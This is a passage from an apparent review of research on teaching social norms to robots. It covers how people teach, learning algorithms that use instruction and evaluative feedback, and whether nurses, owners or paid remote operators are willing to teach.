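The context of a norm is a concept of this kind, so the same weakness could affect norm teaching. Suppose a nurse wants a robot to announce itself when it brings medication into an occupied room. If she corrects it only on morning rounds with elderly patients, it cannot tell whether the time of day or the patient's age matters. One correction on a night shift with a young patient would show that neither does. She would also need a near miss, such as telling the robot that it need not announce itself when the room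 is empty. People seem to be bad at thinking of near misses, and a nurse on a busy ward has little control over which cases come up.

But she has an advantage over Simon's teachers because she can state the rule. Cakmak and Thomaz gave their participants three fixed sentences, and the participants could not use them to say that colour matters only for the top piece.

### What helps people teach better

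In a second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz tested whether guidance would help. After teaching the simulated robot "house" in their own way, 20 people taught it a new concept, "ice cream". The researchers asked half of them to use as few examples and questions as possible, and explained the ideal strategy to the other half. In the table, steps include both examples and test questions, and the average covers only people whose robot ended up classifying everything correctly.

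| | No guidance ("house") | Asked to use few examples | Taught the strategy | Ideal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot classified everything correctly | 18 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | always |
| Robot had a single rule left | 8 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | always |
| Average steps until everything was correct | 8.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 2 |

Asking people to be efficient did little except make some of them stop too early. Explaining the strategy more than halved the number of steps. Some of the gain over the first round could come from practice, but both groups had practised equally, and the difference between them was statistically significant. People still had trouble with the near misses, even with written instructions in front of them. Many kept changing the same feature, for example by showing the robot several wrong colours when one was enough. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore suggest that people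 supply the positive examples and the robot asks about the boundaries itself.

A robot can also help its teacher by showing what it has learned. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot a puzzle like sudoku, with tokens of different shapes, colours and sizes. On each of up to 25 turns, a participant put three tokens in front of the robot and typed what they meant to teach, in at most ten words. The robot learned only from the tokens. For example, three blue tokens taught it the concept "blue", and three tokens of different shapes taught it that no shape may appear twice in a row or column.

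One group of 50 received feedback on their intentions. A language model read what the participant had typed, and a program compared it with what the robot had learned, using the score

S = 1 − m/n

where n is the number of concepts the robot learned on that turn and m is how many of those the participant had meant to teach. A score of 0 means that everything the robot learned was intended. If it learned nothing, the score is 1. Feedback came from the average over all turns so far. A second group found out only whether the robot had learned something on the last turn, and a third received no such feedback. Every five turns, all three groups saw the robot attempt the puzzle.

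People given feedback on their intentions taught the robot 81% of the concepts it needed, compared with 73% for people told only whether it had learned something and 68% for people given no feedback. The advantage over no feedback is fairly certain (p = 0.0032). The advantage over the simpler feedback is less certain, because it barely reached significance in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance which group will do better. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

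The published formula for the score can also fail to penalise teachers for leaving things out. If someone means to teach both colours and shapes but the tokens teach only colours, then m and n are both 1 and the formula gives a perfect score of 0. The paper's worked example gives this case 0.5, so the program may have used a slightly different formula.

Richter and colleagues conclude that the feedback improved people's understanding of how the robot learned, but their results are stronger evidence that it improved people's teaching. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who received feedback on their intentions rated their understanding at 2.06, slightly lower than those without feedback (2.28). They were also very frustrated (4.56 out of 5), as were the other groups. It seems that people can teach better without knowing why, as long as they get feedback when a lesson has gone wrong.

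Smaller studies suggest the same. In *Helping robots imitate*, Alissandrakis, Syrdal and Miyake (2011) had people demonstrate a household task to a robot that sometimes reported a misunderstanding. The paper recommends that robots' appearance and behaviour accurately show what they can understand and do. In *Analyzing people's complex task teaching process to a robot*, Ramaraj describes people teaching a robot to cook a pizza without knowing how many arms it had or whether it could check that the oven was hot. These gaps in their knowledge led to failed lessons, but people found ways to recover. In *Enabling Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, ten students taught a robot a puzzle by talking to it, and their survey answers suggest that teaching became easier with practice.

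After the nurse on the ward objects to "Maria", the robot could give her a useful signal just by asking, "Should I use surnames for all patients?" She would know at once whether it had drawn the right conclusion, and could add that the children on the ward are an exception. A robot that replied only "understood" would repeat the mistake of the robot in the table-laying study.

### From teaching tasks to teaching norms

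Most of this evidence concerns blocks, shapes and puzzles, and there are reasons to think people could be either better or worse at teaching norms.

Many people have taught norms to others, as when parents correct children or nurses train new colleagues, but hardly anyone has taught another person which token combinations activate a concept. Yet this experience may not make people as skilful at teaching as it seems to. In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn reviews research on human tutoring and finds no support for several common beliefs about what tutors do. He also finds that human tutors behave much like a certain class of computer tutoring systems and are about as effective.

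A language model would also learn despite many of the teaching mistakes that defeated the earlier robots. The robot whose arm bobbed up and down in the light did not infer that "lower your arm when the light is on" normally means "and keep it there". A current language model would very likely infer this, along with most of what people leave unsaid. In Richter and colleagues' experiment, the language model that scored the teachers could match a sentence such as "different shapes and colors" to the right concepts, but the design withheld those sentences from the robot. Had the robot learned from them directly, many failed lessons would have succeeded. Much of the apparent weakness of human teachers in these studies was therefore a weakness of the learners, or of the limited means of communication between them.

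However, a model can fill in only what it could have learned elsewhere. People leave out what they take for granted, and for nurses who have worked together for years, that includes their ward's routines as well as common sense. The model would supply the common sense, but if nobody mentioned that the corridor lights stay off until seven, it would guess based on other hospitals. The remaining omissions are therefore mostly local norms, the ones for which teachers are supposed to be indispensable. Nurses may leave out less than the participants in these studies did, since they have seen what confuses new staff, but a robot will not always need to be told the same things as a trainee.

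People teaching norms, unlike people teaching tasks, must also convey deontic force, or how strong an obligation is. English speakers often phrase strict requirements gently, and a nurse who says "you might want to knock first" may mean that the robot must always knock. In the wall-building study, a test was phrased with the same politeness, as "feel free". None of the experiments described here measured whether a learner could tell how strong a norm was from what its teacher said.

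Evaluative feedback has a further ambiguity. If a robot takes a short cut between two people who are talking and a nurse says "no", she may mean that it was rude or that the route leads nowhere. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) gives the teacher separate channels for how effective an action was and whether it was socially acceptable, and warns that a teacher with a single channel may blend the two judgments. Separate channels remove the ambiguity only if people can keep the two judgments apart while they work, and they may find it easier to give a spoken reason ("they were talking").

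Checking what the robot has learned is harder too. Several people in the wall-building study ended their lessons by asking the robot to build a wall, to see whether it had learned. A nurse cannot arrange for a doctor to be at the bedside whenever she wants to test the robot. She could ask it what it would do, but models that answer questions about norms correctly do not always follow them. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed about one *NormGym* test in ten after the researchers had told it the norm.

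Recent studies each come closer to real conditions in one respect. Wang and colleagues used a physical robot, but it only appeared to learn. Tarakli (2026) had primary school pupils teach a robot in their own classrooms by giving it evaluative feedback. This suggests that such teaching does not require much skill, but the study's aim was to help the children learn. Neither study was about norms. In a direct test, nurses would teach their ward's norms to a robot that runs on a current language model, and colleagues who took no part in the teaching would then judge how it behaves in new situations. Comparing it with a second robot that had the same model and the ward's written policies but no teacher would show how much the nurses had added.

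## How a robot learns norms from instruction and feedback

Suppose a nurse tells a robot to announce itself before it enters a patient's room. The robot then has to work out what she was correcting, update what it had stored about patients' rooms, and use the new norm the next time it applies, probably at another patient's room. This last step largely determines how much teaching a robot needs. If each correction covered only the case that prompted it, the ward's staff would have to correct the robot again in every new case.

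### The Norm Learning Game

Malle and colleagues built their 2020 method around corrections of this kind. Researchers first give the robot a starting norm base, which Malle and colleagues picture as a cube with contexts along one edge, actions along the second and deontic force along the third. Each norm occupies one cell, and a slice through the cube contains all the norms for one context, such as a patient's room. The robot treats any action without an entry in a slice as irrelevant in that context, so the slices stay small.

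To improve the norm base, the robot plays the Norm Learning Game with people from the community where it will work. A teacher first describes a situation, such as the robot being at the front desk when the supervising nurse asks it to take Ms. Jones her medication. The robot proposes a sequence of actions, and the teacher comments on it. The first version of the game uses only text and a later one would use virtual reality, so a bad proposal harms nobody. This makes the game particularly useful for teaching prohibitions, since the robot can propose a forbidden action and learn that it is forbidden.

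The robot looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty for broken norms, but it gets no reward for complying. Otherwise it could accumulate endless reward just by not crashing into things.

Suppose the robot proposes to walk straight into Ms. Jones's room. Malle and colleagues describe three errors that could cause this. The robot may have the wrong context, perhaps because it thinks the room is empty. The teacher then names the right context and can point out the features that identify it. Or the robot may have the right context but lack the norm about announcing itself, so the teacher adds the norm. Finally, the robot may know the norm but give it too little weight. If it rates announcing itself at 0.2 and efficiency at 0.3 (the first figure is invented), it will skip the announcement to save time. The teacher can say that the announcement matters more than speed, and the robot then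 raises the first value above the second. Her comment fits any value above 0.3, up to 1, though a graded word such as "required" would narrow the range.

All three errors can produce the same behaviour, and the wrong repair causes new mistakes. If the robot mistook an occupied room for an empty one and the teacher told it to announce itself, the robot could add the norm to the wrong slice and start greeting empty rooms. In the first version of the game, teachers choose from fixed types of feedback, so they must diagnose the error themselves. In later versions, the robot would have to infer the type of correction from ordinary speech. The list has no entry for norms that a community has dropped, although a teacher could presumably set their force to zero.

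The 2020 paper proposes the game, but its experiments tested which norms people know, not whether a robot could learn from their corrections.

### One reward model for instruction and evaluation

The game does not specify exactly how a robot should adjust its numbers after a comment. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues proposed an algorithm that uses both instruction and evaluative feedback to update a single reward model.

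Their simulated robot moves around a grid of 5 by 10 coloured cells. It must reach a cell of the goal colour and avoid the colours that stand for prohibited rooms, but it starts without knowing the value of any of the five colours. It uses its current estimates of these values to calculate how good each move would be, and it chooses the moves it rates higher more often. When the teacher names the right action, the robot changes its estimates to make that action more probable. When the teacher scores an action the robot has taken, the action becomes more probable if the score is positive and less probable if it is negative.

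A simplified example shows how much more information an instruction can carry. Suppose a robot could do ten things at a patient's door and keeps a value v for each. It chooses action i with probability

P(i) = e^v_i / (e^v_1 + … + e^v_10)

All the values start at 0, so each action has a probability of 10%. With a learning rate of 1, an instruction raises the value of the right action by one minus its probability, or 0.9, and lowers every other value by that action's probability, or 0.1. The right action then has a probability of

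e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 9e^−0.1) ≈ 0.232

If the teacher instead gives one wrong action a score of −1, the value of that action falls by 0.9 and the other nine values rise by 0.1. The right action then has a probability of

e^0.1 / (e^−0.9 + 9e^0.1) ≈ 0.107

| Feedback | Right action | Criticised action | Each remaining action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – | 10% |
| Instruction | 23.2% | – | 8.5% |
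| Criticism, scored −1 | 10.7% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| Criticism, scored −2 | 10.9% | 1.5% | 10.9% |

Harsher criticism hardly helps, because even if the teacher ruled out the wrong action completely, nine others would remain and the right one would have a probability of only 11.1%. The gap between instruction and criticism widens as teaching continues. Three instructions raise the probability of the right action to 58%, while criticism of three different wrong actions raises it to 12.5%. Praise for the right action is as effective as an instruction, but a robot that guesses at random would choose that action only one time in ten.

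The actual algorithm adjusts the values of colours rather than of individual moves, so corrections generalise. Criticism for entering one red cell lowers the value of red, which changes what the robot does near every red cell. But this helps only if the robot's features match the norm. A nurse might send a hospital robot out of a patient's room because a doctor is examining the patient. If the robot's only feature were the type of room, it would learn to avoid all patients' rooms.

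Hsiung and colleagues tested the algorithm with programs that simulated human teachers. Some of these programs scored a move by how much it improved the robot's long-term prospects. With this feedback, robots that gave weight to distant rewards reached the goal but broke many norms, while robots that gave them little weight broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal. This happened because the robots treated each score as a judgment of their latest move, although it also reflected overall progress. Teaching worked better when the program scored only the latest move and penalised immediate violations.

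The researchers then combined this better kind of evaluation with instruction in different proportions. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to help the robot reach the goal. They judged 70% instruction and 30% evaluation the best compromise, but the proportions made only a modest difference. The simulated teachers knew the best move in every cell and chose between the two methods at random, so the 70% figure is not a target for nurses.

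*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* reports that the robot learned faster and performed better when teachers could give broader instructions about which rooms were acceptable to pass through, instead of commenting on individual steps.

### Robots that stored norms as explicit rules

Other researchers in this period had robots store norms as rules that a person could read and correct. Tan and colleagues give the clearest demonstration of a single correction that generalises. In a video, their robot Baxter is about to throw away a red object when a user says, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot concludes that it must not throw away this object, that the object belongs to the speaker, and that it must not throw away the speaker's things in general. It then leaves the other red objects alone because it correctly predicts that they are the speaker's too.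 It predicts ownership from an object's position and colour and from when each person last handled it.

In simulations where nobody stated a rule, the researchers told the robot which actions were allowed on particular blocks. There were 20 blocks, and three people owned five each. When the robot had this information for every block and was certain who owned what, the rules it inferred predicted 99.5% of the permissions correctly. When it had information about only a quarter of the blocks, its rules predicted 78.7% correctly, compared with 58.3% for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. The rules inferred from so few examples often differed in meaning from the real ones, since many rules can fit five blocks.

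A person can correct such a rule by stating the right one. Even then, Tan and colleagues' robot assumes that the speaker may have left out a condition. "Don't touch my stuff" might apply only while the speaker is using it, so the robot narrows the rule if it contradicts earlier permissions. It never widens the rule to cover everyone's belongings, because a speaker who meant that would have said so. The robot handles only prohibitions and treats everything else as allowed, whereas Scheutz and Little's cautious shopper does the reverse.

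A robot can ask about norms instead of waiting to be corrected. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, took the humanoid robot Pepper to ten places at Penn State University, two of each of five kinds, such as libraries and kitchens. At each place, Pepper guessed what kind of place it was in, then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to do things like talk loudly or walk. It recognised four of the five places whose kind it already knew, and identified four of the other five as new. An experimenter typed in the correct label for each place and answered Pepper's questions using earlier norm studies, so the test involved no independent teachers.

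Pepper applied each answer to every place of the same kind, which led to a conflict when the experimenter said that talking quietly was not allowed in the first library but was allowed in the second. Pepper stores its confidence that an action is permitted as a range between 0 and 1, and the second answer widened this range from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. The wider range does not show whether the two libraries have different norms or one answer was wrong. Pepper's questions also could not reveal deontic force, since a "yes" to being quiet in a library means that silence is allowed but leaves open whether it is required. Ayub and Wagner left the use of these norms in choosing actions to future work.

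*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a program that people teach in ordinary sentences. The program records what people demand ("You should not steal") separately from what they do ("People sometimes steal"). But it interprets both "should" and "must" as "obligatory", which discards much of the difference in force between the two words.

The program gives each sentence a weight of 0.9 and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, in case the sentence is unreliable. Two sentences that agree leave only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 uncommitted, for a combined weight of 0.99. In one example, the program receives five statements about eating on a bus. The driver and a sign say that people may, two friends say not to, and a stranger says that people should. The driver's statement counts no more than a friend's, and the evidence comes to about 0.48 for "optional", 0.48 for "forbidden"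 and 0.04 for "obligatory".

This program adopts a norm after one sentence, but a single contradiction makes the norm uncertain again. After 100 teaching sentences, it correctly answered all 94 test questions. The questions covered the same norms it had just learned and used two fixed phrasings, so they tested whether it had understood and stored the sentences, not whether it could apply a norm to a new case.

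### Corrections in current robots

People no longer need to use fixed sentence patterns with robots built on language models, and language is an efficient way to correct these robots. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes methods that learn almost twice as fast, in elapsed time, from people's comments as from their choices between two attempts. This is partly because the person has to watch only one attempt and can choose what to comment on.

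The most detailed recent experiments are about movements, so they are only indirect evidence about norms. They use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) corrected the movements from such a model without changing the model itself. A person watched a failed attempt and wrote a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turned this into a small adjustment, and the system added it to the robot's movements at the right moment.

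After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, reusing one corrective sentence throughout each series of ten attempts raised its successes from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two tests with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new object. In simulation, corrections fixed 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks but only 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. They worked only when the robot had the right target and plan but had misjudged how far or how hard to move. In more than 70% of the failing instructions, it had the wrong target or no workable plan, and a push cannot direct it to "the other bowl". The researchers also wrote the corrections themselves, so ordinary users might do worse.

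Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their robot learns nothing from the sentence and only replays the correction. This can do harm when the correction isn't needed. In one microwave task, replaying a correction on all 50 attempts fixed five of the nine failures but spoiled eight of the 41 successes. Applying a norm outside its context can cause the same problem. For example, a robot that announced itself at every door would wake patients on the night round.

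Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, add the missing context. A person takes control when the robot is going wrong and describes the problem, for example that the mug should stay upright when the robot places it on a plate. A vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, proposes an explanation for the correction, and the system checks it against all the corrections of that type. It then stores the explanation as a cost:

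C = G × (K + λT)

G is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. K increases as an action departs further from what the person wanted, T increases as the action does less to advance the task, and λ sets how much T counts. The robot considers several possible movements and chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost. G works much like the context of a norm, and keeps the robot from taking the mug's angle into account when washing it.

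With five to eight corrections per task, this method reached 61.0% task progress on real robots, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The corrections also worked for new positions, objects and scenes without further teaching. This is good evidence that a handful of corrections can generalise, though it doesn't show that one is enough. The system uses the positions of objects, which cameras can measure, to decide when a correction applies. Defining G as "a doctor is examining the patient" would be much harder, because a doctor who is only chatting may stand in the same place.

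A robot can instead keep norms as text, which lets it store conditions like this one directly. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) describes a home robot that keeps a list of triggers and actions and revises it each day. The robot is instructed to treat human feedback as authoritative, but if someone does a task that it was supposed to do, it is instructed to assume that its trigger was probably too strict, not that its help was unnecessary. A resident who likes making her own tea would therefore have to say so, or the robot would offer more often to make it.

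*NormGym* provides the best evidence on how well a model applies a stated norm to new situations. GPT-5.6 Sol passed most of the tests once it was told the norm, even though each test had new starting positions and goals, and half used a different layout from the one used for learning. So one complete sentence can cover many situations. But the researchers stated each norm in full, whereas a nurse who says "not now" leaves the robot to work out why its visit is unwelcome at that moment.

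No study described here measured how well a robot applies one such incomplete correction of a social norm to other situations. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) tests this kind of transfer for physical skills. Participants correct a robot while it places a cup upright on a table, and the researchers then check whether those corrections help it place a box upright on a shelf. To test norms the same way, staff could correct a robot at one patient's door, and researchers could count its mistakes at other doors, including some where the correction should not apply.

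Using a correction at the right time is probably harder for a robot than remembering it. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested current models as household robots in simulated weeks, where a resident's remark on Tuesday might matter on Thursday. The models were generally good at remembering remarks like this. They tended to do worse when they had to reason about what a resident had seen or heard earlier, or fulfil a request while keeping to safety constraints and household rules. In the researchers' own setup, the robot also had to search its memory for what it had learned from past conversations, so even a perfectly stored correction would be useless if nothing about the next patient's door prompted the robot to look for it.

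## Whether people are willing to teach robots

A nurse corrects a robot for calling a patient "Maria", but it does it again the next morning. She could correct it a second time or get on with her round. Teaching the robot is not part of her job, and the patient doesn't seem to mind.

The fifth premise of the argument for human teachers is that ordinary people are willing to teach norms to robots. Their willingness depends on the circumstances. Someone might happily teach a robot for half an hour if a researcher asks and pays her, but lose patience if the robot keeps making the same mistakes. She might also be very patient in a laboratory but never correct a robot at home, where nobody asks her to. Malle and colleagues hope that robots will learn from the people around them every day, so their proposal depends mainly on this unprompted teaching. But most of the evidence comes from people who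 had agreed to teach.

### Teaching at a researcher's request

Many people will teach a robot if a researcher asks and pays them. In the experiment reported in *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, 220 participants taught a simulated healthcare robot over 15 trials. Their trust in the robot changed with its progress.

In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) studied what such teachers do when a robot makes mistakes. They paid 62 people $4 each for an online session of about 15 minutes. Participants watched six short videos of a robot arm making a salad. In two, the arm added the right ingredient. In the other four, it failed to grip a cup of tomatoes, poured from an empty cup, spilled onion outside the bowl, or added dishwasher pods.

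After each video, 32 participants could rate the arm's behaviour as "good" or "bad", or name a movement it should have made. The other 30 typed comments in their own words. Everyone had to give one to five pieces of feedback per video, and they marked the part of the video each piece applied to.

People put more effort into their feedback when the robot had made a mistake. Those who chose from fixed options marked shorter stretches of video, spent more time, and gave instructions more often for mistakes, while they tended only to judge successful attempts. People who typed their feedback wrote longer comments about mistakes, but there was no sign that they spent more time (p = 0.672). One typed "you'll get it next time" after the arm missed the tomatoes, which gave the robot nothing to learn from but suggests that some people are inclined to encourage a robot as they would a pupil, even in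 a recorded video.

Participants responded to the dishwasher pod mistake with a plain "bad" more often than to the other mistakes. One explained that the robot seemed not to know a concept, which is hard to teach through a series of movements. This person was willing to teach but lacked a good way to do it. Many norm violations are similarly hard to correct through movements, so a robot that accepts only a few fixed kinds of feedback could make its teachers seem less willing than they are.

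Because participants had to give feedback, the experiment doesn't show how many would have chosen not to. In general, paid experiments are better evidence of how people teach once they have agreed to than of whether they would agree without pay.

### Teaching a robot that keeps making mistakes

In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2023) had students at the University of Waterloo teach a Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a mobile base. Each student taught it in five sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, held six days apart on average. In each session, the student showed the robot five household objects, typed the objects' names on a tablet, and then tested whether it could point to the right object. Students could also test it on objects from earlier sessions and reteach anything it got wrong as often as they liked.

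Sixty participants each completed all five sessions with one of three versions of the robot. One version trained only on the objects from the latest session, so it forgot the older ones. Another stored a separate summary of each kind of object, so new objects did not overwrite old ones. The third kept every image and retrained on all of them each time. The table shows averages over the five sessions, with trust on a scale from 1 to 5 and workload on a scale from 0 to 100.

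| | Forgetful robot | Robot with stored summaries | Robot that retrained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first session | about 50% | about 50% | about 60% |
| Correct answers, last session | about 25% | about 50% | about 45% |
| Trust | 1.88 | 2.86 | 2.67 |
| Reported workload | 28.3 | 26.4 | 26.2 |
| Times a participant showed each object | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

Trust in the forgetful robot fell from 2.52 in the first session to 1.51 in the last, which is close to the bottom of the scale. Its usability score also dropped, from 73 to 59 out of 100. But participants did not report a heavier workload as the sessions went on, whichever robot they had. Those with the forgetful robot also showed it each object about as often as other participants showed theirs.

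People can therefore lose trust in a robot without finding it more tiring to teach. This is encouraging for the fifth premise because it removes one reason to stop. Only three of the 63 people who signed up dropped out, although the pay was a flat 6 Canadian dollars a session, with no bonus for staying. But this doesn't show that people would keep teaching without appointments or pay, as they would have to if their own robot forgot last week's lessons.

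People may also have adjusted to the forgetful robot by expecting less of it. In later sessions, many tested it on more new objects than old ones. Ayub and colleagues suggest that some users may care only about new objects. If people treated norms this way, a ward's staff might check that the robot had learned this week's rule about surnames and never find out that it had forgotten what to do in an evacuation.

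The participants were all students aged 18 to 37, and they taught a robot about objects in a laboratory. People might be more or less patient when teaching norms, because breaking a norm can embarrass people in a way that confusing two cups does not. If a robot walked in on an examination for the third time, staff might urgently want to correct it, or they might want to get rid of it.

Teaching a robot may make people more patient with it. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned participants either to teach a virtual robot interactively or to supervise it as it learned to follow norms in a healthcare setting. The researchers controlled the robot's performance, which went from many mistakes to almost none over 15 trials. Teachers lost less trust in the robot after its early mistakes than supervisors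 did, and they came to trust it more with additional tasks. Both results held even when the robot learned slowly. Random assignment makes the difference good evidence that teaching affects trust, and not just that trusting people prefer to teach.

Ayub and colleagues' participants also taught their robots interactively, but their trust did not grow over the sessions, even with the two robots that remembered most of what they had learned. The most likely explanation is that those robots never got better at the task. They learned more objects but still chose the wrong one about half the time, whereas Chi and Malle's slow learners eventually improved. Teaching a robot may help it keep people's trust through a bad start, but perhaps only if the robot then visibly improves.

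Trust is also an imperfect measure of willingness, since someone who trusts a robot completely has no reason to keep checking it. Wang and colleagues' experiment with the shape-sorting arm is a better measure because participants could choose whether to step in. They tended to leave the incompetent robot's mistakes uncorrected. Correcting every mistake would have taken three times as much work as with the competent robot. People may have grown tired, or decided that the robot was not learning. Either would be a problem for a robot that is new to a ward and still has most of its norms to learn.

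Wang and colleagues expect that as robots become common, people will mostly supervise them and correct their mistakes instead of teaching them directly. If so, people could be less patient with robots than the teachers Chi and Malle studied. It is hard to say how much less patient, because correcting a robot is part of teaching it.

### Teaching unprompted in daily life

Correcting a robot at home or at work takes time, and the person who does it may get little of the benefit. Suppose a home robot shuts the door on a courier who has brought a parcel for the neighbours. Its owner spends 30 seconds explaining that it should point out the right house. Such mistaken deliveries are rare, so the explanation will save her perhaps 5 seconds in total, which isn't worth the trouble for her alone. But if the manufacturer passes the lesson on to the robots of 10,000 households and each household saves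 5 seconds, together they save 50,000 seconds, or almost 14 hours (the figures are invented).

Robots could realistically share what they are taught. Scheutz's *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning* describes a future in which teaching one machine a task teaches it to every connected machine. The total value of a lesson would then grow with the number of robots, while the teacher's own benefit would stay the same.

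House rules are different because teaching them can save people time. Suppose the owner's family keeps the hall clear, but the robot leaves the laundry basket there every morning and someone spends 10 seconds moving it. If explaining the rule takes 30 seconds, the family makes up that time in three days.

It takes longer if the robot is a poor learner. If a correction costs c seconds, succeeds with probability q, and then saves s seconds a day, the teacher recovers her time after an average of

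c / (q × s)

days. With a robot that learns from only half of its corrections, the wait doubles to six days. Forgetting can remove the benefit altogether. If the robot forgot the rule every two days, the owner would spend 30 seconds each time to save 20, and she might as well move the basket herself.

If this reasoning is right, people will teach their robots local rules and neglect general ones. The experiments described above can't test this prediction because they took place by appointment. To test it, researchers could record the corrections that owners make over several months and count how many would also apply in other people's homes.

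If the prediction is right, neglect of general norms may do less harm than one might expect. Language models already contain a lot of information about these norms, and what they lack is mostly local rules, which owners would have the strongest reason to teach. The main exception is norms specifically for robots, which models also lack. Since these apply in every household, no single owner gains much from teaching them.

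Owners also have little to gain from teaching norms that protect other people. In one of Scheutz's examples, a robot told to build a fence has to know not to take materials from the neighbour's fence. The owner gets her fence either way, though the neighbour may complain. Scheutz asks what should happen if an instructor isn't interested in giving ethical guidance. In a hospital, teaching a robot to knock benefits the patient more than the nurse.

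Having more potential teachers doesn't necessarily help, because each of them can wait for someone else to do the work. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that teaching the robot a certain rule takes one nurse 30 seconds and saves every nurse on the ward 60. A nurse who thinks only of her own time will be undecided if there is a 50% chance that nobody else will teach it. With a single colleague, this balance requires each of them to stay silent half the time, so the robot learns nothing in 25% of cases. With nine colleagues, each nurse stays silent with a probability of

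0.5^(1/9) ≈ 0.926

and the chance that all ten do so is 0.926^10, or about 46%. On these assumptions, a robot with ten potential teachers is less likely to learn the rule than a robot with two. Real nurses can do better by agreeing that one of them will teach the robot.

These calculations assume that people care only about saving time, which is too simple. People write encyclopedia articles and product reviews for strangers without pay. Some would correct a robot out of concern for a patient, or because its behaviour annoys them. Correcting a robot may also be easier than correcting a colleague, who might take offence. In a controlled study that varied how involved people were in teaching, Tarakli found that deeper involvement made people feel more invested, although their opinion of the robot depended strongly on its transparency and behaviour. People who have begun to teach a robot may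 therefore continue for reasons that have little to do with time.

People's willingness to teach also depends on how long a correction takes. If the owner could just say "he wants next door" and the robot worked out the rest, the correction would take her about 3 seconds and save her 5, so even the lesson about couriers would be worth teaching. Better language understanding could therefore make people more willing to teach than any appeal to their public spirit would.

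### Paid teachers and remote operators

A company that sells many robots can solve much of the incentive problem by paying people to teach general norms. At the rate Huang and colleagues paid, 30 seconds of teaching costs about 13 cents, which is very little for a lesson that saves households 14 hours. Developers of language models already do something similar when they pay people to rate answers during post-training.

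A hospital could also make teaching the robot part of a nurse's job, just as it asks experienced nurses to train new ones. Whether teaching saved the nurse time would then matter much less. The hospital would have to decide whether the robot's better behaviour justified her hours away from patients.

In homes, one form of paid teaching is remote operation, in which a person controls the robot from elsewhere and the manufacturer uses the recordings to train it. The clearest example is NEO, a humanoid household robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July that the company expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month. It also reported that operators would control the robot at first because it could not yet work fully on its own.

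Buyers can have NEO do simple jobs by itself, such as opening doors for guests, fetching things, and turning off the lights at night, according to The Robot Report. For a chore the robot doesn't know, 1X invites owners to schedule a session with a "1X Expert", who guides it through the work, helping it learn. According to OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*, the company had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch, so it is hard to tell how much of the work these experts would do.

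SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article about the robot, explains how a session works. The expert is a 1X employee in the United States, who sees the home through two cameras in the robot's head and controls its movements with a virtual reality headset. The expert can connect only after the owner has arranged a time and then let them in by voice or phone. Lights on the robot's head change colour while someone else is in control. Owners can also put on a headset and guide the robot themselves.

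Under this arrangement, owners contribute access to their homes more than skill as teachers. 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 expect to provide data from their homes, because the company can't improve the robot without it. Sharing is optional, and 1X promises that the robot will also work for owners who refuse. Abdullahi, in *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, describes the first buyers as customers who will also help train the next generation of assistants.

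Børnich values the operators' work highly. In an interview covered in Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, he describes a "data pyramid" with recordings of that work at the top. When the robot's own model fails, an operator steps in, which produces a small amount of very good data for retraining. Videos of people doing tasks, including ordinary internet videos, are lower in the pyramid.

The company also hopes to need less of this help. In a press release, 1X (2026) called a new model for NEO the first major step towards robots that can teach themselves to do anything a human can. The model learns from a vast amount of internet video and then from robot data, and the company says it can handle objects and places it has never encountered. This is a manufacturer's claim about physical tasks. Even if it is correct, video of other people's homes has the same gaps as other observation, and would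 not show a robot which mug belongs to whom.

Remote operators have a similar gap in their knowledge. An operator can show NEO how to load a dishwasher and probably knows not to read letters on the table, but can't know that this family keeps the hall clear unless the owner explains it. That takes her about as long as explaining it to the robot. She may still prefer to tell the operator, who will understand a vague explanation and can ask a sensible question. But she may have to explain the rule again to the next operator unless the company has stored it. Paid operators are therefore a good source of general norms but a poor source of house rules, while the incentives predict roughly the opposite for owners.

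*Human-Interactive Robot Learning* argues that attention to massive datasets is overshadowing work on robots that learn by interacting with people. In the dataset approach, people demonstrate a task first, and robots then learn from the data in isolation. Remote sessions could support either approach. If the company only adds recordings of the sessions to a common pool, the owner may not see a lesson's effect until a later software update. The experiments on trust suggest that this delay would matter, because people respond to progress they can see.

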